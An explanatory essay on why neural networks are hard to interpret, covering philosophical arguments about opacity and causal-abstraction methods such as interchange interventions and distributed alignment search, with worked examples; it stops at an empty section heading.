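# Explaining neural network behaviour through causal and hierarchical knowledge models

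## What neural networks, causal models and hierarchies are

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. An automated training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps. Anyone with a copy of a network can run it and read all of these numbers, but even its developers usually cannot say why it gave one answer and not another, a condition called opacity.

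Many attempts to explain neural network behaviour use two older ideas, causal models and hierarchies. Statisticians and philosophers use causal models to work out what would happen if someone changed part of a system. A hierarchy is a system built in levels from parts that people can study more or less separately.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which takes in several numbers and outputs one, called its activation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common function replaces any negative total with zero. For example, a neuron with this function, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5 turns inputs of 1 and 1 into 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give a total of −0.5, so it outputs 0. After training, the weights stay fixed, while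 the activations change with every input.

Neurons are arranged in an input layer, an output layer and "hidden" layers in between. A network with more than one hidden layer is called deep, a usage that *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) follows. Training compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. People choose the number of layers, the measure of error and the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, points out that people specify how a model learns without specifying what it learns.

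Present-day language models mostly use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. That running list is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. An attention module first brings in information from other positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. If h stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

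h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer. (A rescaling step, which matters little here, is missing from these formulas.) The residual stream at the end is therefore the initial encoding of the text plus everything that every attention module and MLP has added along the way, and researchers can split it into those separate contributions.

The MLP is a small network with one hidden layer. It computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases and σ is the function described above. The hidden layer typically has far more neurons than the residual stream has numbers per position. When researchers refer to a neuron in a language model, they usually mean one in this hidden layer.

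### Why the weights do not answer the question

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls neural networks "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, since anyone can inspect all the weights and compute with them. But people lack an interpretation of those computations. Even with a complete and correct list of every multiplication that led to an output, they could not say what the network had detected.

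A well-known failure of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet, shows the difference. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image does not explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers found the explanation by looking inside the network, where some neurons respond to both images and text. Knowing this, one can also predict what CLIP will do with other labels.

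Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to the contents of memory. A reader cannot understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are, or a weight without knowing what the activations it connects represent. Testing inputs cannot replace this knowledge, because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size. Barez and colleagues note that two networks can also agree on every output while one relies on a sound rule and the other on a fragile shortcut.

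How opaque a network is also depends on the person trying to understand it. Kästner and Crook treat opacity as relative to that person's interests and existing knowledge, so an explanation that satisfies a user may not help a developer understand the network.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and rules that specify how each variable depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. One of its rules is Flame = Gas level × Igniter, and another makes the cooking of the meat depend on the flame. Intervening on a variable means removing its usual rule and setting its value from outside, while leaving the other rules unchanged. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. The flame then no longer depends on the gas level or the igniter,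 but the cooking of the meat still depends on the flame.

Intervening on a variable can give a very different result from observing it. The same encyclopedia entry describes a woman, Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days without knowing it. The deficiency separately raises her daily chances of eating a banana and of getting a migraine, each from 10% to 90%. Bananas have no effect on migraines.

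Over 1,000 days, Cheryl has 200 deficient days and eats a banana on 180 of them. She also eats one on 80 of the other 800 days, which makes 260 banana days. Migraines follow on 162 of the 180 deficient banana days and 8 of the other 80, so the migraine rate on banana days is 170 out of 260, or about 65%. On days without a banana it is about 12%. Suppose someone makes her eat a banana every day. She still has migraines on 180 of the 200 deficient days and 80 of the other 800, a rate of 26%. If someone forbids bananas altogether, the rate is again 26%, so giving them up would not reduce her migraines. The correlation comes entirely from the deficiency, which causes both the banana eating and the migraines, and the intervention cuts the link between the deficiency and the bananas.

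The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes as things that can be manipulated to change their effects. A barometer reading is correlated with a coming storm because both depend on air pressure, but changing the reading would not change the weather.

Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

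Correlations alone often cannot show what causes what. For example, if X, Y and Z are all correlated, and X and Z become independent once Y is known, then X may cause Y and Y cause Z, Z may cause Y and Y cause X, or Y may cause both. Interventions can distinguish these possibilities. Neural networks are unusually good subjects for interventions because a researcher can overwrite any activation and rerun the computation. In a brain or an economy, interventions are difficult and sometimes impossible.

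A neural network already fits the definition of a causal model, with its activations as the variables and its arithmetic as the rules. That model has too many variables to explain anything to a person, so the practical problem is to find a smaller one that is still true of the network.

### Hierarchies and near-decomposable systems

The study of complex systems gives one reason to hope for smaller descriptions. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses "hierarchy" for any system made of interrelated subsystems, each with subsystems of its own, down to whatever level the investigator treats as elementary. No part has to be in charge of another. For example, organs consist of tissues and tissues of cells, and a book divides into chapters, sections and sentences.

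Many hierarchies are nearly decomposable, which means that the components within each part interact much more strongly with each other than with components of other parts. Simon illustrated this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. If the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle at first, then after several hours it is nearly the same throughout each room but still differs between rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough from then on. After several days the temperature is almost uniform across the whole building. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through their average temperatures.

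The idea can be stated exactly using a square table of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles. If cubicles in the same room are listed next to each other, all the large entries fall into blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. Simon acknowledged that hardly any imaginable systems meet this condition, yet those that do seem to be common in nature.

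He explained that with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. When the telephone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus has only about 44 chances in a million of adding all 1,000 parts without interruption. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, though the exact expected number of steps gives a ratio nearer 2,000. He did not take the figure seriously as an estimate for biology. Even so, complex systems arise much faster when stable intermediate forms exist. It is less clear that this applies to neural networks,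 because training adjusts all the weights together and does not assemble finished pieces.

Simon also argued that people can understand a nearly decomposable system because they can ignore most of the detail of how its parts affect one another. They might largely fail to notice or understand a complex system without this structure, since analysing it would take more memory and calculation than they have. He left open how far the world appears hierarchical because it is, and how far because people fail to notice whatever is not.

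A network's layers do not determine whether it is nearly decomposable. Each neuron in an MLP's hidden layer can draw on every number in the residual stream at its position, and all the modules of a transformer read from and add to that stream. If a trained network is nearly decomposable, training must have produced the strong and weak connections that make it so, and researchers have to look for them.

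### Mechanistic explanation

Biologists face a similar task with organisms, which also have no design document. Philosophers of science call the biologists' approach mechanistic explanation. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes it as "explaining why by explaining how", a phrase from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. The investigator identifies the parts of a system, finds out what each does, and shows how their organisation produces the behaviour. A mechanism can contain other mechanisms, and the investigator stops at whatever level suits the people who need the explanation.

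Kästner and Crook distinguish three activities in this work. Decomposition breaks the behaviour into sub-functions. Localisation assigns a sub-function to a particular part of the system. Recomposition rebuilds the system from what the investigators have learned.

One worked example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues. The team sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families according to the visual patterns that activated them most strongly. Some neurons appeared to detect curves, and the team traced their connections back towards the input. Neurons that respond to simple edge-like patterns fed neurons for lines and early curves, which fed the curve detectors. In tests with artificial images, the curve detectors responded to curves whatever their colour or fill, which counted against the rival explanation that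 they recognised a few particular curved objects. The curve circuit involves about 50,000 parameters. One member of the team set the weights of a blank network by hand to carry out the same steps, and its responses closely resembled those of the original.

This is good evidence, mainly because the study combined the hand-built copy with the tracing. A matching copy alone would show only that the proposed steps are enough to produce the behaviour, and a different computation might produce it too. The study covers only one function in the early layers of an image model. Rabiza accepts that analysing a network function by function does not guarantee knowledge of the rules that govern the whole.

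### Three meanings of "inherently opaque"

People who call neural networks inherently opaque can mean quite different things, and philosophers have classified opacity more finely than is necessary here.

The boldest claim is that neural networks are opaque in principle, meaning that no human could understand them with any tool. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes any system based on neural networks as opaque both in practice and in principle. Establishing this claim requires an argument that also covers methods not yet invented, so the failure of existing methods is not enough.

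A network may also be opaque because of how it came about. Duede observes that the algorithm develops during training, so nobody can look up what it was meant to be. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates opacity about a trained network's predictions from opacity about the learning process, and argues that even full access to the learning mechanism does not remove the second kind. These points seem right about where networks come from, but it may still be possible to work out afterwards what training has produced. Biologists explain organisms even though they evolved without a designer.

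The most modest claim is that networks are opaque to present tools. Barez and colleagues agree that current explanations are often incomplete and become very resource-intensive for large models, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. They call these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", which is a forecast based on research still under way.

Much of the dispute depends on which of these claims a speaker means. Someone who calls a network opaque because nobody designed its algorithm does not contradict someone who has reconstructed part of that algorithm.

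Researchers and philosophers have taken six main positions on the opacity of neural networks. Some hold that it is inherent and that explaining individual outputs will not remove it. Others think a small causal model can summarise a trained network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on that network, a relation they call causal abstraction. Many interpretability researchers instead explain behaviour through features (the properties a network represents internally) and circuits (the connected parts that compute with those features). A few have recently argued that individual neurons are already mostly readable. Another group would build networks around human concepts and causal graphs from the start. The last group thinks knowledge belongs in explicit programs and world models, which people can read and correct directly.

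## The view that the opacity is inherent

Many AI researchers assume that neural networks are opaque by nature, which Facchini and Termine call the "received view" in the technical literature. These researchers attribute the opacity to the networks' complexity and "sub-symbolic" character, meaning that the individual numbers in them do not stand for anything a person would recognise. An influential philosophical argument for the view comes from work on computer simulations.

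### Humphreys's argument

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly the steps that matter for knowing how it produced its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* explains that learning more can sometimes overcome ordinary opacity, while essential opacity depends on the limits of what a person could ever learn. Humphreys held that simulations are essentially opaque to humans because no person or group can follow so many computations.

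Applied to neural networks, the argument is that nobody can explain a network's output, because that would require surveying the relevant steps that led to it, and there are too many for anyone to survey. On this view, highlighting a few influential words or pixels would not help, since it leaves out nearly all of the steps.

The claim about the number of steps is hard to dispute. A language model with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications for every token. Someone who checked one multiplication per second without a break would need almost 32 years for a single token. A team could share the work, but no member would know all of it.

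There is also a serious argument that explaining a computation requires surveying its steps. A short summary might omit a step that the output depended on, and the obvious way to rule this out is to examine the omitted steps.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys never settled what counts as a relevant step. If a step is a large piece of the computation, such as solving the equations for one moment in time, there may be few enough for a scientist to know them all. If a step is a single addition, nobody can know every step, but it is doubtful that every step matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed fixing the definition by calling a process opaque when people cannot check every step of its justification by hand. Beisbart replies that this only restates a familiar problem in programming. Programmers deal with it by running their code on problems whose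 solutions they already know.

Going through every step of a computation would not be enough to understand it. Beisbart imagines a "super-scientist" who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not know which earlier values made a later one large, or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

Beisbart also argues that people can sometimes explain a result without knowing the individual computations. For example, the British climate model HadCM3 predicted that average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can explain this figure by citing the starting conditions, the model's equations and the evidence that the program solves them correctly. It is much harder to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. Beisbart therefore treats opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how hard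 it is for people to know and understand why a result arises.

In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their program took over a month to work through 1,834 cases, and no human can check the whole proof by hand. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, nevertheless consider the program transparent, because Appel and Haken knew what it was doing at every stage and why. By contrast, if mathematicians trained a neural network to recognise four-colourable graphs, they would not know what procedure it followed, even if they never found an error.

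So explanation does not always require surveying every step. Humphreys himself conceded that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact formula for something that scientists now have to simulate. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million, 500,000,500,000, without anyone having to survey the individual additions, and a short proof explains why the formula works.

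Defenders of inherent opacity still have a good reply, which is that someone has to discover a short description of what a trained network does, and there may not be one. Climate scientists wrote their model's equations, and Appel and Haken designed their algorithm, so in those cases the short description existed before the long computation. Humphreys also gave little weight to what people could do in principle, so the claim that a suitable summary must exist somewhere would not satisfy him.

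The argument for essential opacity shows that a computation is opaque to people who have to follow it step by step, not that it is opaque in principle. For neural networks, it supports only the claim that they are opaque to present tools. The way to answer the argument is to find a shorter description of the network's computation and show that it is true of the network.

Some philosophers accept the opacity but deny that it matters much. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without understanding its inner workings, as long as other methods independently check its results. That seems right about trust in such settings, but a reliable network may be just as hard to explain as an unreliable one.

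### Søgaard's five properties

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which features make a network opaque and distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it produces its outputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot tell how its weights and biases resulted from the training data.

Søgaard tests whether a property is sufficient for opacity by adding it to a small model that everyone considers transparent. Examples include a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, and naive Bayes, a classifier that combines a separate probability for each feature of the input.

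| Property | Meaning | Sufficient for inference opacity? | Sufficient for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It computes with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output is not just a weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its parameters have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training uses small batches of data in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

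The argument that size causes opacity uses film reviews as an example. A person can understand a verdict that rests on four positive words outweighing two negative ones. As reviews get longer, there are eventually too many relevant words for anyone to keep in mind, even though each word contributes separately. Size does not make training opaque, because each parameter of a naive Bayes model is a simple statistic calculated from the data.

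Continuity alone does not make a model opaque, since people understand small naive Bayes models, which compute with continuous probabilities. On nonlinearity, Søgaard gives a two-step example. If x is above 30, replace it with 3x + 4. If the result is above 15, multiply it by 4 and add 3. A reader can work out that this leaves x unchanged up to 15, gives 4x + 3 above 15 and up to 30, and gives 12x + 19 above 30. A long chain of such steps would be hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes the difficulty to the chain's length. As for instrumentality, a hidden neuron combines several inputs into one quantity, much as physicists use mass as shorthand for volume times density.

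Because training is incremental, even a network with two parameters is training-opaque. Thousands of examples may have affected each parameter, and the final values can depend on the order of the examples, which nobody recorded. However, a network's origin does not affect how hard its inferences are to understand. Training begins from random weights, and these could, though it is extremely unlikely, exactly match the weights another network acquired through training. The two networks' inferences would then be equally hard to understand, although one network had learned nothing. This is a strong reply to the argument that people cannot understand a trained network because nobody designed its algorithm.

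Søgaard hypothesizes that "No small models are inference-opaque", but acknowledges that there is no proof that size is the only source of opacity. Size alone may also not be enough to make a model opaque. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints reaches any one of them after about 20 yes-or-no questions, so a person can easily explain a single output even if the whole tree is too big to take in. The number of parameters that affect the same output at once seems to matter more, and in neural networks that number is usually very large.

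If size is the problem, the remedy is a smaller model that stands in for the large one. Søgaard compares this to summarising a novel, where a shorter summary has to leave more out. The best summary minimises

(disagreement with the network's outputs) + λ × (number of nonzero parameters in the summary)

where λ sets how much brevity counts. Existing methods do badly on one side or the other. Researchers can often delete 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000. Maps of influential pixels are short enough to understand, but studies have found them unreliable.

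This formula measures only whether the summary's outputs match the network's, so a summary can score well without reaching them in the same way.

Søgaard's result about size supports the claim that networks are opaque to present tools. It would support the claim that they are opaque in principle only if some networks had no summary that was both faithful and short enough for people to understand. Such networks may exist, because some problems have no solution that depends on only a few variables. The result about incrementality concerns opacity about where networks come from, which developers can reduce by keeping a full record of training. The record would be enormous, so they would need to summarise it too.

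### Burrell's and Boge's distinctions

Søgaard considers only opacity that comes from the algorithm. Jenna Burrell's broader 2016 analysis, as summarized by Doboszewski and Elder, identifies three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. For example, COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether people will reoffend, is opaque because it is proprietary, though its documentation indicates it is not too complex to understand.

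Opacity that comes from secrecy or technical illiteracy is not inherent in any sense, because the owner of a secret program could publish it, and people who lack technical training could get some or ask an expert. Only the opacity that comes from scale and complexity remains when experts have full access, and it supports the claim about present tools.

Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. Søgaard reports that Boge also claims the second kind does not reduce to the first and is unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts that it is unique to them, because people find other large machine-learning models hard to interpret too.

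Boge seems right that we can find out what a network relies on without knowing how it learned to. In one test Boge discusses, physicists trained a network to tell simulated signs of a new particle from background data. When they removed the information about the particle's mass, the network could no longer do this, at least for one version of the particle. This showed that the network had relied on that information, but the physicists had not worked out how it had learned to.

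The researchers could run this test because they already suspected that mass was important. Such a test is harder to run when a network has learned a pattern that nobody has thought of, which is most likely when scientists use networks to look for something new. Opacity about how a network learns comes from the network's origin, but opacity about what it has learned is a limit of present tools, unless the network relies on concepts that humans cannot grasp.

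### The argument from complexity science

Duede and Davey describe the procedure for training a network as transparent, and students in a first course often have to program it themselves. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* attributes the remaining opacity to the complexity of the learning process.

The argument treats training as a dynamical system, a system whose state changes over time according to a rule. The state is the set of all the weights, and the training data are its environment. At each step n, training changes weight i as follows:

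wᵢ(n+1) = wᵢ(n) − ε × gᵢ(w(n))

Here ε is the size of the step, and gᵢ is the rate at which the error on the current example rises as weight i increases. That rate depends on w(n), the set of all current weights, so each weight affects how the others change.

This feedback is one of three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. In a system with feedback, it is often impossible to find a usable formula for how every part will develop, so researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them. Some published findings about networks have failed to replicate.

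Training is also sensitive to its starting point. A standard example is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which biologists have used to model populations. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.53, while 0.52 becomes about 0.996. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio found that changing the range from which developers draw a neural network's initial weights could alter the test error by as much as 12%. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network learned with one choice of initial weights and failed to learn with another.

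The remaining property is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the network's predictions flipped on 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have anticipated by looking at the data.

The paper concludes that some opacity "may be irreducible", because networks could not learn as they do without these properties. This is the best argument that networks are opaque because of how they come about. Neither full disclosure nor faster reading would remove this kind of opacity.

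Even so, the evidence is weaker than the comparison with chaotic systems suggests. Weather forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, whereas developers can record every weight and rerun the training. According to the paper, developers cannot anticipate the general course of training without running it. The experiments on initial weights compared different ways of choosing them rather than testing the effect of a tiny change to one weight. Glorot, Bengio and He's team also understood the effect of initial weights well enough to control it, working out rules for choosing weights that keep signals from growing or shrinking too much between layers. Developers still use these rules.

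Another reply is that training can be described in less detail. Ecologists can write equations for how fox and rabbit populations rise and fall without predicting every encounter between the animals. The paper itself suggests that finding the right level of detail may be a promising route for machine learning. Even if learning remained opaque, researchers might still be able to explain the finished network, because its inferences depend on its current weights.

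### Müller's deep opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, starts from the need to justify decisions. A customer whose bank refuses them a credit card wants a reason, and an account of what caused the refusal may not be enough. Müller calls the opacity shallow if the bank could find out the reason but does not tell the customer, standard (or "black box") if the experts do not know the reason either, and deep if they could not find it out however hard they tried.

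The last of these concerns what people might be able to learn from a set of data, although it sounds like opacity in principle. Suppose a hospital removes the names from its records and publishes them. If only one patient in the area has a certain nationality, someone may be able to identify that patient by combining the records with another source. The hospital can test existing methods, but it cannot know what future methods will reveal or what other data people will have, so it cannot tell patients everything they are consenting to.

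Müller's argument is convincing on this point, but it does not show that a network's behaviour is inexplicable. Nobody can list everything future researchers might discover in a network's weights, but the same is true of a cell, and biologists can still explain how it divides. To explain why a network gave a particular answer, researchers need to find what produced that answer, but they do not need to examine everything else the weights contain.

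Differential privacy partly remedies even the problem with data. Analysts add random noise to limit what anyone can infer about one person by any method. In one version, each survey respondent tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and the rest answer yes or no at random. If 40% of all the answers are yes, about 25 percentage points come from random answers and the other 15 from the truthful half, so the true rate is about 30%. The analysts learn the group's rate but cannot tell whether any one person's yes was true.

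## The view that a causal model can summarise a trained network

A small model can match a network's outputs but reach them in a different way. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and colleagues therefore argue that a small causal model explains a network only if it also predicts what the network will do after someone changes its internal state. They call this relation causal abstraction.

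This view is the most direct reply to Humphreys's argument. Researchers propose a short description of the network's computation and then test it with experiments. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compare the approach to studying the weather or an economy, where scientists group many small variables into a few large ones.

### The condition an abstraction must meet

The theory compares two causal models. The detailed model, L, is the network itself, with its activations as the variables. The simpler model, H, has a few variables that people can understand, such as "the first two numbers are equal". An alignment map, τ, gives each variable of H its own group of neurons and a rule for converting their activations into a value of that variable. It leaves out any other neurons.

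H is an abstraction of L if the following holds for every input x and every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in H:

τ(L[i](x)) = H[τ(i)](τ(x))

The left side means intervening on the network, running it and then summarising the result. The right side means summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the simpler model. Both must give the same answer.

A medical example shows how a summary can fail this test. Studies seemed to show that raising total cholesterol could both increase and decrease the risk of heart disease, because the total combines two kinds of cholesterol, HDL and LDL, with different effects. Raising total cholesterol is therefore not a single intervention, and no model that contains only the total can predict the result. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) traces the theory to a 2017 paper by Paul Rubenstein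 and colleagues that used this example. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced causal abstraction itself in 2018.

### The equality example

Psychologists have long used a task called hierarchical equality to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the correct output is the truth value of (a = b) = (c = d), which is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal.

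The obvious algorithm computes X1 = [a = b] and X2 = [c = d], then checks whether X1 and X2 agree. A network could instead carry all four objects forward and compare them only at the last step. Its outputs would be the same, so we could not tell which method it uses by testing it on inputs.

An interchange intervention can. Researchers choose a base input and a source input, and copy the value of one variable from the source into the base. Here they copy X1:

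| | Input | X1 | X2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1, 2, 3) | true | false | false |
| Source | (4, 5, 6, 6) | false | true | false |
| Base with X1 from the source | (1, 1, 2, 3) | false | false | true |

The simpler model predicts that the output will change to true. To test whether the network behaves the same way, researchers run it on the source input and record the activations of the neurons that the alignment map assigns to X1. They then run the network on the base input, replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the computation continue. To pass, the network must output true. It normally outputs false for both inputs, so it can't pass by repeating either of its usual outputs.

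This is a much harder test than probing, which cannot show that the network uses X1. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare a successful probe to working out a word from the ripples its letters made when thrown into a pond.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers make many. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output:

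IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[network's output after the swap = simpler model's output after the same swap]

The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of swaps. If there are only three possible objects, say a triangle, a square and a pentagon, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. A complete test of X1 uses every pair of base and source, which takes 81² = 6,561 swaps. If the network gives the predicted output on 5,905 of them, the IIA is 0.90. Testing X1 and X2 together, with a separate source for each, takes 81³ = 531,441 swaps. In larger tasks, researchers test a sample of the swaps.

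Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small network for this three-shape task, with four neurons for X1 and four for X2, and confirmed by computer that the algorithm matched it on every swap. This shows that a network can meet the condition, but not whether training produces such networks.

An IIA score means little without a baseline. Suppose a network always answers correctly, and researchers swap neurons that have no effect on its output. The output never changes, which is the right result whenever the base and the source have the same value of X1. In the three-shape task this is true of 3,645 of the 6,561 swaps, so these neurons would score 0.56.

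### Distributed alignment search

Early tests assumed that each variable had its own separate group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed how this assumption can hide a perfect match. Their example is a network with two hidden neurons that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It computes

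h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is right on all four possible inputs.

The simpler model stores the first input as V1 and the second as V2, and outputs true if both are 1. If the base is (0, 1) and we copy V1 from the source (1, 1), both variables become 1, so the simpler model predicts true.

Suppose the first neuron stands for V1. Its activation is −0.34 on the base and 0.60 on the source. The second neuron's activation on the base is 0.94. After the swap, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is less than 1.8, so the network outputs false and the test fails.

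The problem is that the weights have rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees, which leaves each neuron with a mixture of both. Rotating the activations back gives two new quantities:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

These equal x₁ and x₂, apart from rounding. The base is (0, 1) in the new coordinates and the source is (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. The total is now 1.88, and the network outputs true, as predicted. The simpler model was correct, and only the alignment map was wrong.

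In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds it by trial and correction. It makes a swap along some set of directions, compares the network's output with the simpler model's prediction, and adjusts the directions slightly to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed, although a related method does the reverse and trains the network to match a causal model. Each swap replaces the base activations h_base with

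h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

where the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1. The bracket measures how far the source and the base differ along those directions, and the formula changes nothing else. In the two-neuron case k is 1 and the direction is (0.94, 0.34).

Researchers still have to choose which layer to search and, in the original version, how many directions to use. Restricting the alignment map to rotations matters because, without any restriction, almost any network could match almost any algorithm.

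### The original results

The first experiments, reported by Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied BERT, an early transformer. Its task was to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. The team considered 36 locations inside BERT and chose the most promising. The effects of swaps there matched a simple algorithm on four sets of examples, the largest with 98 members. The team had found those sets by searching for examples on which the swaps worked, so this was weak evidence about BERT as a whole.

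Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned the approach into a general method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They tested it on harder sentence pairs, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A tree-shaped algorithm gets the right answers by comparing matching words, then phrases, then whole sentences. BERT was right on 88% of the test pairs and partly followed the causal structure of this algorithm. An LSTM, an older kind of network, was right on 46% and did not follow it at all. The comparison would have been more informative if the LSTM had also learned the task, because a network that fails at a task has no successful method for researchers to find.

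DAS gave much cleaner results. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the equality task until it made no errors, and then compared three simpler models. These are the best scores for each:

| Variables in the simpler model | IIA with DAS | IIA with groups of whole neurons |
|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| X1 only | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| The identity of a | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Chance is about 0.50. The high scores all come from the first hidden layer. By the third layer, neither X1 nor X2 could be found with better than chance accuracy, presumably because the network had already combined them. The scores were measured on the data used to train the alignment, so they may be somewhat too high.

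The team also checked whether the part of the network that stood for X1 only recorded the objects a and b. They tried to find the identity of a within it and scored 0.51, so the network seems to have computed the relation "equal" and dropped the objects.

The same check gave the opposite result for BERT. DAS found a perfect match (an IIA of 1.00) for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the same part of the network could be split almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into a record of the first word and a record of the second. BERT was storing the two words there, not the relation between them. A description can therefore have a perfect IIA score and still be misleading, so researchers also need to test rival descriptions.

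As a further check, the team ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there was so much random structure to search. The team took the results as reassurance that DAS cannot create new behaviour from nothing, but the rise in IIA is also a reason for caution with very large networks.

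Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, brought the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They added a way to learn the number of directions automatically. Alpaca had to say whether a price, such as 3.50 dollars, lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55, and it was right 85% of the time. The team wrote down four causal models, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

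- One checks whether the price is above the lower limit, and leaves the other comparison to the final step.
- Another checks both limits separately and then combines the results.
- A third finds the midpoint between the limits and measures how far the price is from it.
- The last treats the two limits as a single interval.

The two models that check limits reached an IIA of 0.85 or more, as high as can be expected given Alpaca's own accuracy. The midpoint and interval models peaked at about 0.72. This is good evidence that Alpaca checks limits, but 0.72 is not negligible, since it is roughly halfway between that ceiling and the 0.60 or so that a random rotation scored on the same two models. Wu and colleagues also warn that a search may miss a match that exists.

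### Recent applications to language models

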